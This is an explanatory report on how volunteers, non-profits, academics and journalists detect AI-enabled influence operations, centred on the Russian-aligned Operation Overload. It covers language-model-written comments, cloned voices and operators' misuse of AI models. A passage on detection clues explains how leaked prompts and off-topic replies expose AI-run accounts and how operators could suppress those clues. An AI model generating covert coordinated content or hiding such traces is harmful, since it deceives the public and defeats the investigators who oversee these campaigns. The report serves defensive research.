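# Civil society and volunteer investigators as a check on AI-enabled influence operations

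## Who the outside investigators are and what they oversee

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. Governments run these operations, as do firms that sell them as a service. Social media platforms, AI companies and government agencies all employ people to look for these operations. Outside investigators are the volunteers, non-profit groups, university researchers and journalists who also look for them, but without a platform's internal data. They rely mainly on open-source investigation, which uses material that anyone can lawfully see or buy, such as posts, web records and company registers.

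Outsiders were investigating influence operations before the platforms reported on them. In 2013 Novaya Gazeta, a Russian newspaper, exposed an office in St Petersburg where paid "trolls" praised Vladimir Putin and the mayor of Moscow online. Each worker reportedly had to post about 100 comments a day (The Moscow Times, *Online, Russia Invents Ukrainians Who Cheer On Its Occupation*, 2025). The platforms began to publish their own findings only after the 2016 US presidential election, in which the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, used thousands of fake accounts. The *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, dates the company's public reporting to 2017. Outsiders now also check what the companies publish. It is unclear how well they can do either job, because generative AI makes operations cheaper and platforms now release less data.

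### What counts as an influence operation

Coordination and concealment define an influence operation, whether or not its content is false. A person who passes on a false rumour in good faith is not running one, and an operation can work entirely with true material. One network that Meta removed in 2026 promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, to readers in the United States. A fact-checker would have found nothing to correct in those articles. The network also ran surveys to measure whether Americans viewed Dmitriev positively. Meta attributed it to ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded.

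Open propaganda also differs in that the audience can see who is speaking. A state broadcaster may mislead, but it does so under its own name. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) sorted about 3,000 of the channels it encountered most often in 2025 and classed 9.5% as official or state-controlled and 90.5% as covert. However, most of the covert share (86 percentage points) consists of "state-aligned" channels that the service has not attributed to anyone, and alignment with Moscow's views does not prove that Moscow controls them.

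Meta removes what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks of accounts that work together and mislead people through false identities. The company says it enforces against the deception whatever the accounts post, and whether they are foreign or domestic. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) points out that activists are typically coordinated but authentic, since they act together under their own names, while a single fake account may be inauthentic without coordinating with anyone.

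Other companies use different definitions, which *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) collects. Twitter's, from 2018, required a reliable link to a government or state-linked actor. TikTok's, from 2023, is close to Meta's but adds an attempt to influence public discussion strategically. Reddit uses the much broader term "content manipulation", which includes spam and vote-rigging, and Google reports on "coordinated influence operations" without defining them. Researchers and governments also have their own definitions. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) adopts one that requires false or consciously distorted information, which would arguably exclude the Dmitriev campaign. The EEAS counts "foreign information manipulation and interference", which includes overt state channels but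 excludes purely domestic campaigns. The sum of different organisations' totals therefore means very little.

The definitions also leave a gap that AI has widened. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which an app sends real supporters a political message that a language model has rewritten in each person's own style, and the supporters post it from their own accounts. Nobody uses a false identity, so the practice falls outside Meta's rule, but readers do not know that a central office wrote the script. The paper cites reporting on one such product, LogiVote, with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Under the definition used here, cyborg propaganda is an influence operation whenever the organiser stays hidden, though it is a hard case because parties have always given supporters things to say.

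An influence operation can also stay within one country. Antibot4Navalny volunteers studied more than 1,360 fake X accounts that promoted the Trump administration for ten months, according to The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration*. Meta has disrupted hundreds of operations, and Russia is the most frequent source in its records, with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41.

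### From AI-made content to AI agents

An operation is AI-enabled when it uses generative AI to make content or personas, or AI agents to run accounts. Networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, according to Hanhijärvi. By August 2026, Meta could identify generative AI in all of the dozen or so networks it described. Its uses ranged from profile photographs to automated production of text, images and video. The EEAS found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, or 27%, up from 41 incidents in 2024.

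Much of the gap between "all" and "27%" probably comes from what each organisation counts. Meta counts a network as using AI if its staff, who can examine the whole network, find any AI in it. An EEAS incident is a single action, such as the release of one fake video, so a network that uses AI only for its profile pictures could produce many incidents with no visible AI in them. Meta also chose which networks to write up, and the EEAS warns that its sample is not representative. Two of Meta's nine numbered case studies do not mention any use of AI, so for those the reader has to rely on the company's summary. The figures support the claim that AI use is now routine among the operations that investigators catch. They do not show how common it is among all operations, or whether the AI content persuades anyone. The EEAS judged much of the AI material it saw in 2025 to be low in quality, with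 little organic engagement.

How operators use AI matters more than whether they use it. At the simplest level, a person asks a model for an article or a portrait, then opens accounts, chooses targets, posts and replies by hand. At the next level, operators build a pipeline that automates some of these steps. An Israel-based commercial network that Meta removed, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, had connected its fake accounts to an AI company's API, which lets software send requests and receive answers in bulk. The accounts could then post comments that fitted the conversation, without anyone writing them, to boost the network's main pages. By contrast, the St Petersburg office of 2013 needed one employee for every hundred comments a day.

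A pipeline follows a fixed routine designed by a person, while an AI agent carries out a series of actions with little human direction. Given a goal, an agent could open accounts, decide which conversations to join, read the replies and change its approach when a message doesn't work. Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen threat actors use such capabilities on a large scale, though it expects to have to defend against them.

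AI can make influence operations harder for outside investigators to detect well before those operations are fully autonomous. Outsiders could spot older campaigns by their copied wording, bursts of simultaneous posting and accounts with almost no history. Kunst and colleagues argue that language models remove many of these signs, since a thousand accounts can now make the same point in different words. Meta replies, in effect, that its detection still works because behaviour and technical traces are hard to disguise completely. They can both be right, because some of the most durable traces, such as the IP addresses behind a set of accounts, are ones only Meta can see. If AI removes public evidence faster than private evidence, outsiders will fall behind platforms even if detection as a whole holds up.

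### The kinds of outside investigator

Volunteers are the least formal group. Antibot4Navalny is an anonymous team that tracks Russia-related operations on X. In 2024 it had one full-time member, some regular contributors and a few dozen followers who helped when asked, according to *Antibot4Navalny*, The Record's interview with one of its leaders. The group says it was the first to expose Matryoshka, a bot network that other organisations then also investigated. It was still following the network in November 2026, when it gave journalists its findings on a campaign aimed at Spain's general election. The Insider reported them in *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026).

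The Baltic "elves" began in Lithuania in 2014 as a group of at most a few dozen volunteers confronting pro-Kremlin trolls in news comment sections and on social networks. Klečková (2022), in *The Role of Cyber “Elves” Against Russian Information Operations*, put the movement at about 4,000 volunteers in 13 countries by 2021. Another count gives around 5,000 in Lithuania alone, so the movement's true size is unclear. Many elves debunk individual stories or shame individual trolls, which is useful but does not map a network. Antibot4Navalny deliberately targets the channels that spread stories rather than individual stories.

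Non-profit organisations have paid staff and can stay with a subject for years. They include the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington; the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in London; and EU DisinfoLab in Brussels. They can investigate without a platform's help, as DFRLab did with the Pravda network, a set of websites that recycle pro-Russian material in many languages. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) used technical traces in the websites to link the network to an IT company in Crimea.

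University laboratories do some of the same work as the non-profits but follow academic norms for method and publication. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, in South Carolina, studies troll accounts and fake news sites. Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, is best known for tracing commercial spyware and takes the same technical approach to investigating influence operations.

Journalists have sources who can provide material that no search of public posts would turn up. In *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, Lyndell (2026) examined the inner workings of Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for fake copies of Western news sites, and identified Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind its European campaign. Journalists also give other investigators' findings an audience. Antibot4Navalny's leader told The Record that promotion, including pitching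 stories to the media, took up 80% of the working day.

Commercial firms are a borderline case. Graphika, an American company that sells analysis of online networks, also publishes investigations that researchers use as they would a non-profit's. NATO StratCom COE's *The Doppelganger Case* cites a 2023 Graphika investigation, along with Meta's own report, as confirmation that Doppelganger had targeted NATO. But a firm may have platforms or governments as clients, and it can keep its best findings for paying customers. Check First, DFRLab's partner on the Pravda investigation, often appears in lists of civil society groups but describes itself as a Finnish software and methodologies company. Reset Tech's *Building an Internet that works for people* describes the organisation as a "fully independent global enterprise" with not-for-profit operations. It seems best to count what such organisations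 publish as outside evidence and to ask, case by case, who paid for it. The same question applies to non-profits, which receive grants.

### What each party can see

No single party holds all the evidence about an operation. The table gives the usual position; leaks, partnerships and court cases create exceptions.

| Evidence | Outside investigators | Platforms | AI companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
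| Public posts | Yes, but bulk collection depends on access that platforms control | Everything on their own service | Same view as an outsider | Same view as an outsider, plus legal demands |
| Login and payment records | No, barring leaks | Yes, for their own service | Yes, for their own customers | Through legal orders or seizures |
| Prompts typed into AI models | No, barring leaks and operators' mistakes | Only for AI tools they run themselves | Yes for models they host; no for open-weight models that users download and run | Through legal orders, where a company holds them |
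| Activity across several platforms | Public traces on all of them | Mainly their own service, plus tips from others | Drafts meant for several platforms, but often not where they appeared | Public traces plus intelligence |
| Web and company records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including some closed registers |

Payment and registration records show how much the second row matters. Meta could report that one Russian network spent about $6,400 on advertisements and paid in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzals. It also knew that another had registered with phone numbers chosen to match its personas' supposed locations. An outsider looking at the same pages would have seen only some posts and perhaps the advertisements.

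AI companies can see an earlier stage, before anything is public. DiResta (2026), drawing on a threat report that Anthropic published that September, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. No study of social media posts could have revealed this. But companies lose this visibility when an operator switches to an open-weight model on a private computer, because the developer then has no record of use.

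Outside investigators have the advantage in the rows about several platforms and about web and company records. Platforms hold fuller data, but their disclosures focus mainly on their own services, which *Disambiguating Disinformation* (2022) identifies as a poor fit for campaigns that spread across many. An outside investigator can follow one fake news brand from its domain registration to its accounts on X, TikTok and Telegram without anyone's permission, as long as the pages stay public.

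What investigators find depends partly on which platforms' data they can get. The EEAS found 88% of its recorded instances on X. It attributed this partly to the fake networks there and the ease of creating accounts, and partly to X's data being easier to get than those of most other large platforms. A platform with few recorded instances may therefore have few influence operations, or investigators may just lack the data to detect them. Apparent changes over time are also hard to interpret. In October 2026 a story spread, promoted by President Zelensky, that Ukrainian drone strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russia's propaganda bots. *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) found that the evidence did not show this. A real chart showed automated traffic falling, but much of the apparent support came from people saying that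 social media felt nicer. DiResta adds that shrinking access to platform data makes such claims harder to check. NATO research on attributing Russian operations in Ukraine also stresses the limits of open-source and partial platform data, and recommends better mechanisms for secure access to proprietary and classified material.

### Two jobs and five tests

People use "oversight" for two jobs that need different evidence: finding influence operations and checking the companies that are supposed to find them. To check a company, an investigator has to show that a network exists and also that the company either could have acted and did not, or told the public something that was wrong.

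Reset Tech's *Under the Radar* tried to check both an influence operation and the platform that carried it. It identified an advertising network of at least 242,000 fake Facebook pages that promoted Russian propaganda alongside consumer scams, and used the finding to question Meta's compliance with the Digital Services Act, the EU law that sets duties for large platforms. Check First's *Influence by Design* (2025) focuses more on the company. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm behind Doppelganger, in July 2023, and the United States and Britain followed in 2024. Check First found that Meta nevertheless kept reviewing and approving the agency's advertisements. Meta itself had publicly tied the agency to Doppelganger in 2022, so the new information was about Meta's conduct, not the agency's role.

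Outside investigators cannot fine a platform or order it to remove anything, so they depend on someone who can. EU DisinfoLab's *Regulatory Challenges & Gaps in Addressing Systemic Platform Abuse* (2025) used a year of election monitoring in four countries to point regulators to possible breaches of the Act, while stating that the exercise was not a legal assessment. By March 2026, the organisation's *Disinfo Update* (2026) was calling civil society "central to the shift towards accountability". EU DisinfoLab has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the claim needs testing against results.

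Five tests are useful for that, and they apply to both jobs.

Coverage is how much of the problem outsiders reach, across platforms, languages and countries. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its exposure, and it matters most when there is a deadline. The report on Matryoshka's Spanish campaign, for example, appeared 18 days before the vote. But hurrying puts accuracy at risk, and this third test covers false alarms as well as missed operations. Antibot4Navalny's leader told The Record that the greatest success of paid trolling is that ordinary users now suspect one another of being trolls, and an investigator who wrongly labels a real person a bot adds to that suspicion.

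The fourth test, independence, is whether the organisation under scrutiny controls the investigator's money, data or leads. Meta publishes threat indicators, such as domains and account names, so that others can search for the same operation. An outsider who starts from these indicators may find more of that operation, but will learn much less about operations that Meta never noticed.

The last test is what changes after publication. A platform may remove the accounts, a regulator may open a case, or the operators may move elsewhere. Meta says of its own record, "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." After years of removals, the people behind Doppelganger kept the original campaign going and added a series of smaller ones. A count of exposed accounts is therefore weak evidence of success, whoever publishes it.

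## Finding the first sign of an operation

Investigations tend to start with something odd, such as an account that asks dozens of newsrooms the same question in one afternoon, or a video in which a British historian calls the president of Ukraine a vampire. Outside investigators cannot search a platform's login records, so they have to wait until part of the operation becomes public or somebody shows it to them.

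### Where leads come from

Investigators probably find the most leads by knowing one network well. Antibot4Navalny's leader told The Record that its volunteers pick out a few "species" of account that look inauthentic, work out what the accounts have in common, and gather evidence until they can show that the whole "crowd" is fake. Then they record what the crowd promotes each night and watch for new accounts joining it. Doppelganger's bots had names starting with D if they targeted the United States, J if they targeted France and R if they targeted Germany, a pattern that someone who came across one account in passing would not notice.

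Operators who reuse a template are easier to recognise. In early 2026, fake front pages of French newspapers, including Libération and Le Parisien, spread online. According to The Insider, Antibot4Navalny (also known as Bot Blocker) found that the full set first came from accounts linked to Matryoshka.

Technical traces can connect accounts that look separate. For *Operation Overload*, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) examined three Telegram channels that had posted the same picture of graffiti within one second of each other. The file's identifiers indicated that a single account had uploaded it about fifteen seconds earlier. One person therefore probably had posting rights in all three channels, though the researchers could not identify that person. New messages can also link to old web infrastructure. Some of the messages they studied linked to sites in the Pravda network,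 which other investigators had already mapped.

Ordinary users supply leads too, often by complaining. A member of one Russian Telegram group wrote, "I'm so fed up with the bots, where is the admin." People who take part in a group every day know how its members talk, and they may spot an intruder sooner than a researcher.

The people whom operators impersonate are even better witnesses, because they know what they did not say. In late 2024, Matryoshka circulated videos in which professors from Cambridge, Harvard and elsewhere seemed to argue against sanctions on Russia. For *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims*, The Insider asked the University of Bristol to analyse a video in which the historian Ronald Hutton seemed to call Volodymyr Zelensky a vampire. The university confirmed the use of AI, and Hutton said the political statements were not his own.

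Leaks are rarer and impossible to plan for, but they can confirm a suspicion. In autumn 2023 Antibot4Navalny saw Doppelganger bots promoting photographs of Stars of David painted on Paris buildings. Nobody had published those photographs before, so the volunteers concluded that the bots' operators were connected to the people behind the graffiti. Three years later, Lyndell described hacked correspondence from the Social Design Agency that included a folder on the Doppelganger group's work. The folder contained reports on the graffiti alongside a false story about a yacht and a fake video threatening the Paris Olympics.

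### Clues that AI removes and clues it leaves

A stolen profile photo used to be one of the easiest clues, and it still catches careless operators. Trefilova (2025) describes "Roman Koshelev", a pro-war account on the Russian network VKontakte whose gym selfie came from a sports-nutrition channel on Telegram. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, can expose such a theft, but it cannot find an original for a computer-generated face. When VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, examined newly created Matryoshka accounts in 2024, all of them had generated portraits, but they also had no biography, location or followers, so they hardly looked like real people.

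Copied text has become less useful as a first sign of an operation because AI-run accounts can vary what they write. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), written with OpenMinds, covers 3,634 automated Telegram accounts that posted pro-Russian comments in channels for residents of occupied Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Deploys AI Bots to Flood Telegram With Propaganda* explains that these accounts replied to earlier messages and adapted their wording to the conversation.

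Influence operations still make language mistakes, but the mistakes have changed. Language models write fluent German or Spanish, but a translated text can keep traces of the original. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a campaign that called Germany's "traffic light" coalition "svetofor", the Russian word for a traffic light. An English or German speaker would be very unlikely to think of that word. Slips like this suggest what language the operators work in, but they don't establish who the operators are.

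The use of AI also creates clues. In late 2024 Graphika found more than 500 Telegram accounts posing as ordinary people, such as US citizens near the southern border and Arab immigrants in America. The accounts posted pro-Russian comments, probably written by a language model, in several languages for readers in the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and the Baltic states. Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) reports that some accounts accidentally posted the prompt the operators used to generate replies. A leaked prompt is unusually good evidence because it shows that a model wrote the text and what the operators asked for.

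The same accounts also revealed themselves by posting replies unrelated to the original post. On 12 December 2024 a Telegram channel about Latin American migration shared a video of a Peruvian police officer raiding a drug den dressed as the Grinch. Within minutes the network had posted 28 indignant replies about US policy and global priorities, some mentioning Ukraine. It left 45 comments about the Israel-Hamas war and US immigration under a skincare advertisement. The prompts seem to have specified political themes regardless of the post's subject. Similar phrasing, shared profile pictures and simultaneous profile changes also linked the accounts.

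Investigators can trace an invented persona when operators use it repeatedly. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) identified over 300 accounts and other assets on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites that featured recurring AI personas. Investigators can also trace synthetic voices, because many fakes begin with real footage. In the videos that cloned professors' voices, the speaker appears on screen only for the introduction, and the picture then switches to other images while the cloned voice continues. An investigator who finds the original recording can see where the fake part begins.

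Most of these clues depend on operators being careless. An operator could filter out leaked prompts with a few lines of code, or tell the model to skip posts about skincare. Investigators know about the operators who didn't take such precautions, but it is hard to say how many others did.

### Operation Overload: the first sightings

One Russian-aligned operation has three names. Antibot4Navalny called it Matryoshka. CheckFirst and Reset Tech renamed it Operation Overload after finding that it extended well beyond X, and other researchers know it as Storm-1679.

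On 4 December 2023 an X account called "Kathe" asked the French channel BFMTV to check a supposed Deutsche Welle report about a Ukrainian artist who had "sawed down the Eiffel Tower". Within hours it had contacted dozens of other French media. It went quiet for two weeks, then posted a picture of graffiti showing Zelensky as a beggar, which a different account asked newsrooms to verify. To any one newsroom, the requests would have looked like they came from a confused reader. The news agency AFP exposed the pattern in January 2024, in a story carried by Kyiv Post, using information from the volunteer group Antibot4Navalny to identify scores of similar accounts. The group was already following Russian bots, and some of those that had promoted the Doppelganger operation were now sharing posts from this one, known as Matryoshka.

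The name refers to Russian nesting dolls. The New Arab explains that each request for a fact-check contained a post from another account in the network, and that other accounts then repeated the process.

VIGINUM adopted the volunteers' name and measured the routine. According to its *Matriochka* (2024), two or three accounts each posted a fake within minutes of one another. After 30 to 45 minutes, two or three different accounts began sharing it in replies to journalists and fact-checkers. They posted every 45 seconds on average, usually for several hours, and the accounts swapped roles between rounds. By June 2024 the agency had counted at least 90 rounds and more than 500 targeted accounts. It dated the first post to 5 September 2023.

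A steady posting rhythm is good evidence that accounts are coordinated, but it does not reliably show that they are automated. AFP had treated posting as often as once a minute as a sign of fake behaviour. VIGINUM agreed that the accounts were fake but thought people were probably running them by hand, since some of the mistakes were unlikely to come from software. One account pasted in text that belonged to another. The operators also tagged an unrelated user called "lobs", apparently mistaking the account for the magazine Le Nouvel Obs.

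AFP and VIGINUM also differed on where the accounts came from. AFP thought most had been dormant before somebody hijacked them. VIGINUM thought most of those active up to February 2024 came from a company that sells X accounts, because some had displayed the company's name a few weeks earlier. Both explanations could be true if such companies sell hijacked accounts.

### The emails

Meanwhile, fact-checkers were receiving emails from apparently concerned citizens who asked them to check the same stories. No search of public posts could have found these emails, and X had no access to them. EU DisinfoLab coordinated an effort to pool them, and 20 organisations gave Atanasova and colleagues 221 emails, the oldest from August 2023.

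Comparing the emails revealed much more than reading them separately. Many were identical, and most came from Gmail accounts whose names combined a first name, a surname and a number. They arrived from Monday to Friday and paused for the Ascension Day weekend, a holiday in many European countries. When a journalist at CORRECTIV, a German non-profit newsroom, replied to one sender with an assessment of the stories, the sender asked whether the newsroom's work could be "seen by as many people as possible". The operators apparently wanted publicity even from a debunking, which may or may not help them.

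The researchers also mapped 100 X accounts that had targeted over 800 organisations in more than 75 countries. One account posted 128 replies within a few hours. More than half of the accounts were still open when the researchers published in June 2024. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* update, released shortly before that year's US presidential election, found that exposure had not discouraged the operators. They had started to target American voters with material that included fake stories about Kamala Harris.

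### More content, and different content

The early fakes needed little AI. Their makers used old YouTube footage, doctored photographs of walls and fake newspaper screenshots. One video claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had stolen and eaten fish from the Berlin Aquarium. A reverse image search traced the man's photograph to a Russian dating site.

A third report followed in June 2025. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* summary says that the researchers had recorded over 700 emails and nearly 600 unique fakes since September 2024, using the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. Gilbert's WIRED article, *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, reports that the researchers counted 230 unique items from July 2023 to June 2024 and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025, between three and four times as many per month. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367, and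 most of the later ones used AI. In one of them, a cloned voice made Isabelle Bourdon, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier, seem to encourage Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD. The real footage showed her discussing a prize.

The researchers attributed the increase to AI tools that anyone can use for free. This is plausible because a cloned voice is quicker to produce than an elaborate plot with forged letters. But the investigators were also collecting more material from more sources by then, so some of the growth may come from better coverage. Their counting rules may also have changed, since the first report listed over 250 items and the later report listed 230 for a longer period.

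The email figures vary even more. The researchers recorded 700 emails, but Gilbert reports their estimate that the operators sent up to 170,000 to more than 240 recipients. That is roughly 700 multiplied by 240, so the estimate probably assumes that every recipient got every email, and it is best read as an upper limit. AI did not write the text of the emails, either.

### Bluesky

As users left X for Bluesky, a smaller rival, the operation followed them. Antibot4Navalny recognised the first videos there because it had already seen them on X. The most widely shared video had only 288 reposts when The Insider wrote about it. Heise online's *Russian disinformation campaigns discover Bluesky* reports that AFP linked about 50 Bluesky posts to the operation, and that the volunteers also saw the operators copying real people's profiles.

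Clemson's Media Forensics Hub took up the search with help from Antibot4Navalny and the dTeam, another collective that tracks Russian operations. Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Operation Overload*, found that the network impersonated moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, who used X but had not yet joined Bluesky. Visitors could easily believe a fake account because there was no real one to compare it with. The fake accounts promoted right-wing German politics in January and February 2025, around the federal election. Clemson's report came out in March 2026, more than a year after the vote, so it is more useful for recognising the next campaign than for protecting German voters in that election.

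By May 2026 the operators were hijacking real Bluesky accounts, including those of journalists, academics and filmmakers. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) reports that Clemson worked with the dTeam on this campaign too. Some owners found out when unfamiliar posts appeared under their names, and said so publicly. Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026) reports that Clemson's Darren Linvill had personally tracked a couple of hundred hijacked accounts and thought the true number was much higher. Bluesky said it had removed 4,907 accounts linked to state-backed influence activity so far that year, but that total covers every state-backed operation on the platform, not just this one.

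### How far the content travelled

The hijacked accounts' posts averaged 50 views before Bluesky took them down. Most other measurements of Operation Overload's direct reach are also low. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) covers about 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok in the second quarter of 2025. Posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like, and analysts saw no substantial organic engagement with the posts they reviewed.

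View counts look more impressive but are easier to fake. CheckFirst and Reset Tech found 13 TikTok accounts whose videos had 3 million views. ISD found more than 60 TikTok accounts over a slightly later period. Some had more likes than views, which usually indicates artificial engagement.

All but one of a Russian operation's 135 posts from early 2025 drew little attention, according to The Washington Post's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025). The exception was a fake video about USAID, the American aid agency, which spread widely after Elon Musk reposted it. An operation whose posts nearly always fail can therefore still reach a large audience if one prominent person believes a post or finds it useful.

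X's response changed over the same period. CheckFirst and Reset Tech complained in June 2025 that X had done very little. ISD found that X had removed 20% of the posts ISD sampled from the first quarter of 2025 and 73% of those from the second, so the criticism may have been fair for most of the period the two organisations studied.

### The German regional elections of 2026

The operation turned to state and local elections in Germany in the summer of 2026, and ISD was still following it. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026) identified 269 posts on X, published on 21 days between 24 June and 1 September. Ninety-four concerned Saxony-Anhalt, and most of those attacked identifiable candidates. One candidate from the left-wing party Die Linke faced four different false accusations in three weeks. None of the posts targeted the AfD or the BSW, which both oppose sanctions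 on Russia.

By then the operation had become predictable. The accounts posted only on weekdays, between 9 am and 9 pm German time, and 61% of the posts appeared between 3 pm and 7 pm. A typical post had one sentence, a long row of tagged news organisations and a fake report with a real outlet's logo. The operators again used doctored newspaper covers, this time of Tagesspiegel and Handelsblatt. Most of the outlets they imitated were German, but only seven of the 269 posts were in German.

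About 40% of the videos seemed to use AI voices. Some began with real clips from Cameo, a service that sells personal messages from celebrities, and continued in a cloned voice. The operators had used one of these clips, of the actor James Marsters, in an earlier campaign against sending weapons to Ukraine. A similar method appeared in the United States two weeks later. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) reports 16 manipulated celebrity videos that told Americans not to vote for Democrats.

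A translation error also pointed to Russian. One Spanish post placed a candidate of the liberal FDP in the "SvDP", which matches a Russian abbreviation of "Free Democratic Party". The engagement again looked bought or automated. One post went from nine views to 114,600 within minutes, and another, from an account with two followers, had 110,200 views but no comments. Maristany de las Casas warns against treating any single sign as proof, but local journalists and officials could learn from the combined signs what to look for and when. ISD published the findings on 4 September, ten weeks after the first post but before the campaign had ended.

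### What the watchers miss

Operation Overload is a favorable test of outside investigators because its operators kept contacting them. They emailed fact-checkers, tagged newsrooms and even targeted Antibot4Navalny's own account. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the operation has also become less of a burden on fact-checkers, at least in Southeast Europe, as they have learned its pattern. An operation that avoided journalists would give outside investigators far fewer chances to learn.

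Experience with one network can also narrow what people look for. Until October 2023, Antibot4Navalny focused on paid trolls targeting Russians and Ukrainians. Doppelganger had by then been active for more than a year. The volunteers came across it through bots promoting a Russian-language video. They assumed the video was meant for the audiences they already studied, and only later saw the same bots addressing France, Germany, the United States and Israel. In 2024 their leader told The Record that the team had spent no time looking for new groups of bots in the previous several months. Recording the known ones took most of its time, partly because Twitter had ended the free data access that its automated tools relied on.

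Better-funded groups can have the same problem. ISD found its 2025 sample by searching for narratives, countries and organisations that Russian operations often target. This works well for finding more Russian material but is less likely to reveal a new sponsor or an unfamiliar subject. Campaigns on familiar subjects can also go unnoticed. The campaign that wrote "svetofor" promoted a fake think tank whose "sovereignty index" praised Russia and disparaged Western countries, and as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had reported it before.

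Language limits coverage too. Investigators have seen Matryoshka posts in Thai, Indonesian, Korean and machine-translated Chinese. European researchers could recognise them because the same network also posts in English. Spotting a campaign that ran only in Thai would require someone who reads Thai and knows what normal political argument looks like in Thailand. Rich countries have gaps in coverage as well. Maristany de las Casas recommends that Germany stop concentrating its monitoring at the federal level, since local authorities and groups lack the awareness, skills and money for this work.

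Smaller and less centralised services get less attention than X. *Il nuovo fronte della propaganda passa anche dai social* (Bondi, 2026) describes a CheckFirst case in which automated cross-posting spread coordinated content across Mastodon and Bluesky before moderators could intervene. ISD reasonably left Telegram out of its 2025 study because the operation's posts there often seemed meant for Russian speakers, but an investigator with a different question would need those posts.

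Closed messaging groups are the hardest to watch because outsiders see a message only if a member passes it on. The pooled emails show that this can work, but their recipients were professional fact-checkers who recognised a suspicious request, and EU DisinfoLab brought them together. Family and neighbourhood chats have no comparable expertise or coordination. Public channels can also go unexamined for a long time. The comments aimed at occupied Ukraine had begun by January 2024, but DFRLab and OpenMinds did not publish their analysis until July 2025.

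## Getting data from the platforms

An investigator who has found a few suspicious accounts usually has to examine hundreds more before claiming that the accounts belong to a network. DFRLab and OpenMinds studied thousands of Telegram accounts, far more than a small team could follow by eye. Telegram makes bulk collection fairly easy, but Facebook, TikTok and X decide who may collect posts, how many they may collect and what they must pay.

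### Seven routes and what they cost

Outside investigators have seven main ways to get platform data. One is scraping, which means using software to collect what a website shows publicly, without using the site's API. The table gives typical conditions, which differ between platforms and change often.

| Route | Cost | Who can use it | Coverage | Delay | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual viewing | Time | Anyone, though some sites require an account | Whatever a person can open and save | None | Low |
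| Paid API | $5,000 a month or more for X's "Pro" tier | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | Public posts, up to a quota | Short | Low if the user keeps to the terms |
| Research API or data library | Often free | Researchers whom the platform approves | Public posts, with limits on volume and use | Weeks or months | Low, but the terms may forbid other collection |
| Scraping | Programming and servers | Anyone with the skills; EU law protects some researchers | What the site shows publicly | None, until the platform blocks it | High |
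| Bought monitoring tools | A subscription, often thousands of dollars a year | Customers whom the vendor accepts | Whatever the vendor has licensed | Short | Moderate, because the vendor's contract with the platform limits use |
| Data donated by users | Recruiting donors and storing data safely | Anyone who can obtain consent and protect the data | What the donors saw or received | Weeks | Moderate, mainly from privacy law |
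| Legal request for non-public data | Staff time and legal help | Vetted researchers at research organisations | Internal data from the largest platforms | About four months for a first decision | Low for the researcher, but the platform can contest the request |

Most investigations combine several of these routes. The Operation Overload researchers, for example, used both public posts and donated emails. Donation is the only route in the table that reaches private messages without a platform's help, but it works badly for mapping a network because the people running fake accounts will not volunteer their data.

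A year of X's Pro tier costs at least $60,000. A university with a grant might be able to afford that, but a volunteer group with one full-time member almost certainly could not. Scraping costs much less but carries more legal risk.

Researchers who collect platform data risk legal action, even when the platform has a weak case. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical research about it, and a US judge dismissed the suit in March 2024. The complaint covered data from Brandwatch, a commercial monitoring tool, as well as scraping, so paying a vendor does not remove the risk. In 2021, Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, over a project in which volunteers donated data on what Instagram had shown them. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that representatives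 of some platforms alluded to possible legal action during meetings with researchers. A small organisation may drop a project after such a hint, because even a successful defence takes months and costs money.

Researchers can also go to court themselves. In early 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data ahead of Germany's federal election. X contested the order. Suing can be faster than applying for access, but few groups can afford it, and a platform's appeal can last beyond the election.

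### How access narrowed

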